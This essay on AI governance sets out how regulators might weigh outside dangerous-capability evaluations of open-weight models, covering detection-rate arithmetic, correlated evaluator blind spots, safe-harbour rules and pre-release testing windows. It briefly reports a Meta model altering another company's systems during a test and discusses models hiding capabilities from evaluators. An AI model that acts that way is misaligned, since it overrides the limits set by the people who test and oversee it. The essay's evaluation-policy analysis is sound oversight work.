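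Finding a fault in a model reduces risk least when the weights are public, because the provider can't repair existing copies and somebody else has to act. When Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3 exposed a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla fixed the browser, which made it harder to attack even though the model was as capable as before. There is no comparably quick repair if a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. The argument for crediting outside evaluations is therefore weakest in biology, where outsiders test little and findings are hard to act on.

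If outsiders can test for 90% of a model's serious faults and find half of those, and a third of the findings lead to an effective repair, then about 15% of the serious faults are repaired as a result of openness. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a regulator should give credit for completed tests and repairs, and none for openness alone.

### Objections to giving credit

Outside results usually come after release, and open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues write. Late results therefore cannot substitute for testing before release, but they can warn the companies that run the model and influence the next release, which often follows quickly. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. A regulator could have used the July findings to decide what to find out about the August model.

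No outside evaluator is obliged to test a model, so a model may never get a serious outside evaluation. A regulator can deal with this by not treating a lack of outside findings as evidence of safety. It could list the risks that matter for a model, record which of them an outsider has tested adequately, and require the provider to cover the rest. For example, a provider might get credit for outside tests of cyberattack risk but still have to cover biological risk itself.

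Nobody can recall faulty copies of a model once its weights are published, which is a reason for caution about publishing them but a poor reason to ignore an evaluation. The copies exist whether or not the regulator reads the results. A warning can also reach many users through the companies that host large models. On the day Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, Willison found that the marketplace OpenRouter already offered the model from seven providers. A regulator could contact all seven in an afternoon, but it could not reach people with private copies.

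The hardest objection to answer is that providers may shift their testing costs to volunteers. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work. If Z.ai could use the results to avoid running its own tests, Epoch AI's funders would have paid for part of Z.ai's compliance. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, sets out the case that AI companies should bear most evaluation costs because they gain most from advanced models. It also warns that evaluators who rely on these companies for business may favour them.

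A regulator could reduce both problems by having providers pay into a fund that a public body distributes. A provider would get credit for an outside test only if it had paid its share, and it would not choose the tester. This would work less well for foreign providers that earn little and have no office in the regulator's territory, and some of the most important developers are in that position.

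### Why a finding of danger deserves more weight

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed in a better attempt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When another team gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A regulator that had treated 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

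Published weights make this problem worse. Evaluators of a closed model can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version without refusals or permission to train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers who have the weights are in essentially the same position as evaluators.

A finding that a model is dangerous is also easier to check than a finding that it is safe. Another laboratory can repeat a successful attack on the same weights, but it can't try every method the original testers failed to think of.

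Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They are right that evaluations cannot strictly prove such a limit, but regulators seldom need strict proof, and a model's failure on a test is more reassuring in some cases than in others. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that a lack of dangerous ability can be strong evidence of safety if the developer shows a large margin. For example, GPT-2, a model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever tools people give it.

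An easy test can show such a margin. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses HonestCyberEval, which gives a model the section of code that contains a flaw. A regulator learns more from failure on this test than from success, because a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find flaws in real software, while a model that succeeds may still be harmless in practice.

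How much a result should count therefore depends partly on how the test compares with the real task. A model that succeeds in an undefended network might still fail in a defended one. But the GPT-4 Turbo example shows that poor tools alone can make a model fail. Failure on an easy test is persuasive evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the evaluators made a serious effort to help it succeed.

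### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. An outside laboratory tests it and finds nothing. Assume that the test never raises a false alarm, but detects only a proportion *d* of dangerous models. The chance that the model is dangerous despite the clean result is

P(dangerous | clean) = 0.2(1 − *d*) / (0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8)

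It is easier to follow with 100 such models, of which 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe.

| Detection rate | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Models with a clean result | Chance that a clean model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 88 | About 9% |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 82 | About 2% |

Both tests provide reassurance, since the chance of danger began at 20%. Whether 9% is low enough depends on the harm. It might be acceptable for a model that could help with minor fraud, but not for one that could help start a pandemic. It also matters where the regulator started. If the regulator had begun at 50% because the model was unusually capable, a clean result would leave about a 29% chance of danger with the weaker test and 9% with the better one.

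The detection rate has to apply to the model that attackers would use. If a model refuses every question in a biological test and the evaluator doesn't go on to test modified versions, the detection rate for those versions is close to zero, so the 20% barely changes.

Real tests raise some false alarms. If the weaker test wrongly flagged 5% of safe models, it would flag 4 of them along with the 12 dangerous ones. A flagged model would then have a 75% chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify an investigation. Investigators could expose many of the false alarms by repeating the test. A model with a clean result would have a 9.5% chance of being dangerous, only slightly higher than the 9.1% for a test with no false alarms.

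Nobody knows how often most dangerous-capability tests detect a capability that is present. Evaluators could estimate this rate by running a test on models known to have the capability, including some that a separate team had trained to hide it. A regulator could reasonably ask for such an estimate before relying on a negative result.

### Do several clean results add up?

Suppose three laboratories test the same models, and each detects 60% of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a dangerous model 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. But laboratories that use the same method are likely to miss the same models.

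If 4 of the 20 dangerous models have an ability the shared method can never reveal, and each laboratory has a 75% chance of detecting each of the other 16, each laboratory will detect 12 on average. The overall detection rate is 60%, as before.

| Who finds nothing | Dangerous models missed by all | Chance that a clean model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 8 | 9% |
| Three, with independent mistakes | 1.3 | 1.6% |
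| Three, with the same blind spot | 4.25 | 5% |
| Three, with identical mistakes | 8 | 9% |
| Three with the same blind spot, plus one using an independent method | 1.7 | 2% |

Even if a thousand laboratories used the shared method, they would all miss the same 4 models, leaving a 4.8% chance of danger. One laboratory using a different method would help far more than the other 997.

There is some evidence of how strong shared errors can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge the relationship between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

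9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

In the main experiment, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case on average. When the models agreed unanimously, they were right about 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right almost always. The finding applies most directly to evaluators who use AI models to grade answers. Laboratories staffed by people may differ more from one another, although they often share software, benchmarks and assumptions about attackers.

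*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compares this result with a safety standard for electronics, under which roughly 0.5% to 5% of faults are expected to affect deliberately different backup systems together. By the paper's calculation, the figure for AI judges from seven companies is about ten times as high.

Safety engineers have long known that two good arguments can share a weakness. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied software supported by both testing and a mathematical check. An error in the specification could undermine both, since the testers and the mathematicians rely on the same account of what the software should do. If two arguments each gave 90% confidence and were independent, together they would give 99%, cutting the remaining doubt to a tenth. In one plausible example,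 the second argument cut it only to a third, which is still a useful gain. In AI evaluation, a shared mistake about what an attacker needs could have the same effect.

A provider could also choose which results to submit. If five laboratories independently run a test that detects a dangerous model 60% of the time, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will find nothing. The provider could then show the regulator only that laboratory's report, even though the laboratory was independent and did its work honestly and competently. A regulator should therefore ask for every result the provider knows about, and search for others.

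### Proposals for release, testing and the division of work

Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, propose release tiers based on safety. Many models could stay fully open. More dangerous ones would go only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data, or would stay in a sandbox where researchers can use the model without holding its weights. AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and test methods. The proposal rightly gives evaluators influence before release, but it depends on clean results, which are the hardest kind to establish. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might never be safe enough to open.

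The article by Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, is about how much testing a regulator may demand. Under the EU principle of proportionality, a required evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced:

- It is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk, which means that it should be realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
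- It is necessary if no equally effective evaluation would be less of a burden.
- It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its value.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. For cyberattacks, a regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval and then require BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers many more flaws and appears to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues also list open-source availability among the early signs a regulator could use to choose a test, so publishing weights could justify more testing.

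The necessity test also provides the best legal argument for letting an outside result replace a provider's own. If a university has already run CyberGym well on the exact weights, making the provider repeat it might add cost but little information. This argument, which Mougan and colleagues do not make, would succeed only if the university's test was at least as effective for the same risk. They acknowledge that researchers still lack good methods for deciding when two evaluations are equally effective.

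Thurnherr and colleagues consider who should design the tests. Government institutes can use classified information and are independent of AI companies, but their work is expensive. Contractors add specialist knowledge, grants to outside groups encourage experiments and replication, and companies have expertise but also a conflict of interest. If a model's weights will be public, the designers of misuse tests need deeper access, because misusers will have it too. It might be sensible for government scientists to design a biological test that uses classified information, and for universities to design cyber tests that anyone can check.

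These proposals fit together fairly well. A regulator could use tiers to decide on release, proportionality to decide how much testing to require, and Thurnherr and colleagues' criteria to decide who should do the testing. It would still need a way for people who find faults on their own to report them.

### Legal protection and reporting for people who find flaws

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a "safe harbor", a commitment not to punish people for testing in good faith.

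Under the legal part of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, the company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical part, it would not close their accounts, or would at least offer an independent appeal. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, protect private data and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Protection would depend on how people had behaved, so criminals who broke the rules would gain nothing by posing as researchers.

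In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. According to the news site CyberScoop, it builds on the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law.

Researchers who run a downloaded model need no account, so protection from account closures matters less to them. It still matters for testing the provider's hosted service and for testing before the weights are public. A company's promise can't protect researchers from criminal law. Even possessing evidence that an image model produces child sexual abuse material can be illegal, so only governments can make that kind of testing legally safe.

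The usual 90-day confidentiality period does not suit open-weight models well. If someone had reported a flaw in Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, the day its weights were due, the period would have ended on 25 October, a day after Moonshot launched the model's successor. A better rule would depend on whether anyone can use the time to make repairs. Mozilla, for example, needs time to repair its browser even if the provider of the model used to attack it cannot repair anything.

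Researchers who find a flaw also need to know where to report it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several models. The team's own system, also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields and can send one report to many developers, security agencies and incident databases.

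*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations subscribe to labels on flaw reports, so that Meta, for instance, would receive every report about Llama 3.3. This could be especially useful for open-weight models, because a flaw may affect the provider, the hosts and every product built on the weights. A hospital running a customised copy could subscribe to the same label if it knew which model its supplier had started from.

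FLARE-AI has two gaps that matter to regulators. It does not prepare reports for bodies such as the EU's AI Office, so a regulator would need its own channel or an arrangement with one of the recipients. The developers consulted were all North American, although Chinese companies provide most of the leading open-weight models. A report about Kimi K3, for example, will be more useful if it reaches someone at Moonshot who is expecting it.

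### Testing before the weights are public

When a provider offers a model through an interface before publishing its weights, outsiders can test it while the provider can still change its plans. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 this way in July 2026, during Moonshot AI's public countdown to the weight release. But the weights were due only 11 days after the launch, which left six full working days for testing.

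The EU's Code usually gives evaluators at least 20 business days, or about four weeks. The planned interval for Kimi K3.1 Pro was also about four weeks, and UK AISI's results were not ready in time. Problems can also take weeks to become public. According to MacCarthy, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 to the public on 9 July 2026 and disclosed on 5 August that the model had altered another company's systems during a test. If Meta had published the model's weights 11 days after that release, the disclosure would have come more than two weeks too late to affect the decision.

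Three conditions would make the interval more useful. The provider should keep the model unchanged, unlike Mistral with Large 4, or give evaluators time to repeat important tests on the final version. It should also give selected evaluators a version without filters and let them train it further on the provider's computers, so they can test modified versions. Finally, it should state in advance which results would delay or stop the release. Otherwise it can treat even a serious finding as useful feedback and publish on schedule.

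Thinking Machines supports staged release in principle, including monitored access and further training on a provider's own computers. It points out that defenders need capable models to prepare for attacks, but that each expansion of access also helps people who would misuse the models. The company wants the stages to move quickly so that what defenders learn stays relevant. This is a fair argument against waiting a year between stages, but a weak one against waiting four weeks.

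A provider can also test thoroughly before any public launch. Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to its Inkling model. FAR.AI tested for dangerous weapons and cyber abilities, Apollo Research for loss of control, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. The company also trained the model further to estimate the worst case, and concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. A period of public testing would be a useful check on that conclusion, but a poor replacement for testing before launch, because the public can already use the model by then.

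### Conditions for each use

The table is an original synthesis of these arguments, and no regulator has adopted it. Its conditions are stricter for substitution because a mistake there can remove the only test before release.

| Condition | Reason to investigate | Evidence in an assessment | Substitute for a provider's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Named as precisely as possible | Exact weights, or a hosted version shown to match them | Exact weights, before their release |
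| Risk covered | Any serious risk | The risk under assessment | The same risk, tested at least as well as the provider would have to |
| Elicitation | Little needed if the test found danger | Tools, budget and number of attempts disclosed | At least equal to a capable attacker's effort |
| Independence | Any source, even a competitor | Funding and interests disclosed | Provider controls neither the choice of tester nor publication |
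| Reproducibility | Enough detail to repeat the finding | Another laboratory could repeat the test | Another laboratory has confirmed the result, preferably by a different method |
| Modified-model tests | Not needed | Needed for a clean result, but not for a finding of danger | Needed |
| Other results | Not needed | All known results, including unfavourable ones | All results, from tests registered in advance |
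| Closest example | Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 | UK AISI's finding of danger in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Outside tests of Apertus 1.5, although the tests are private and the team chose the testers |
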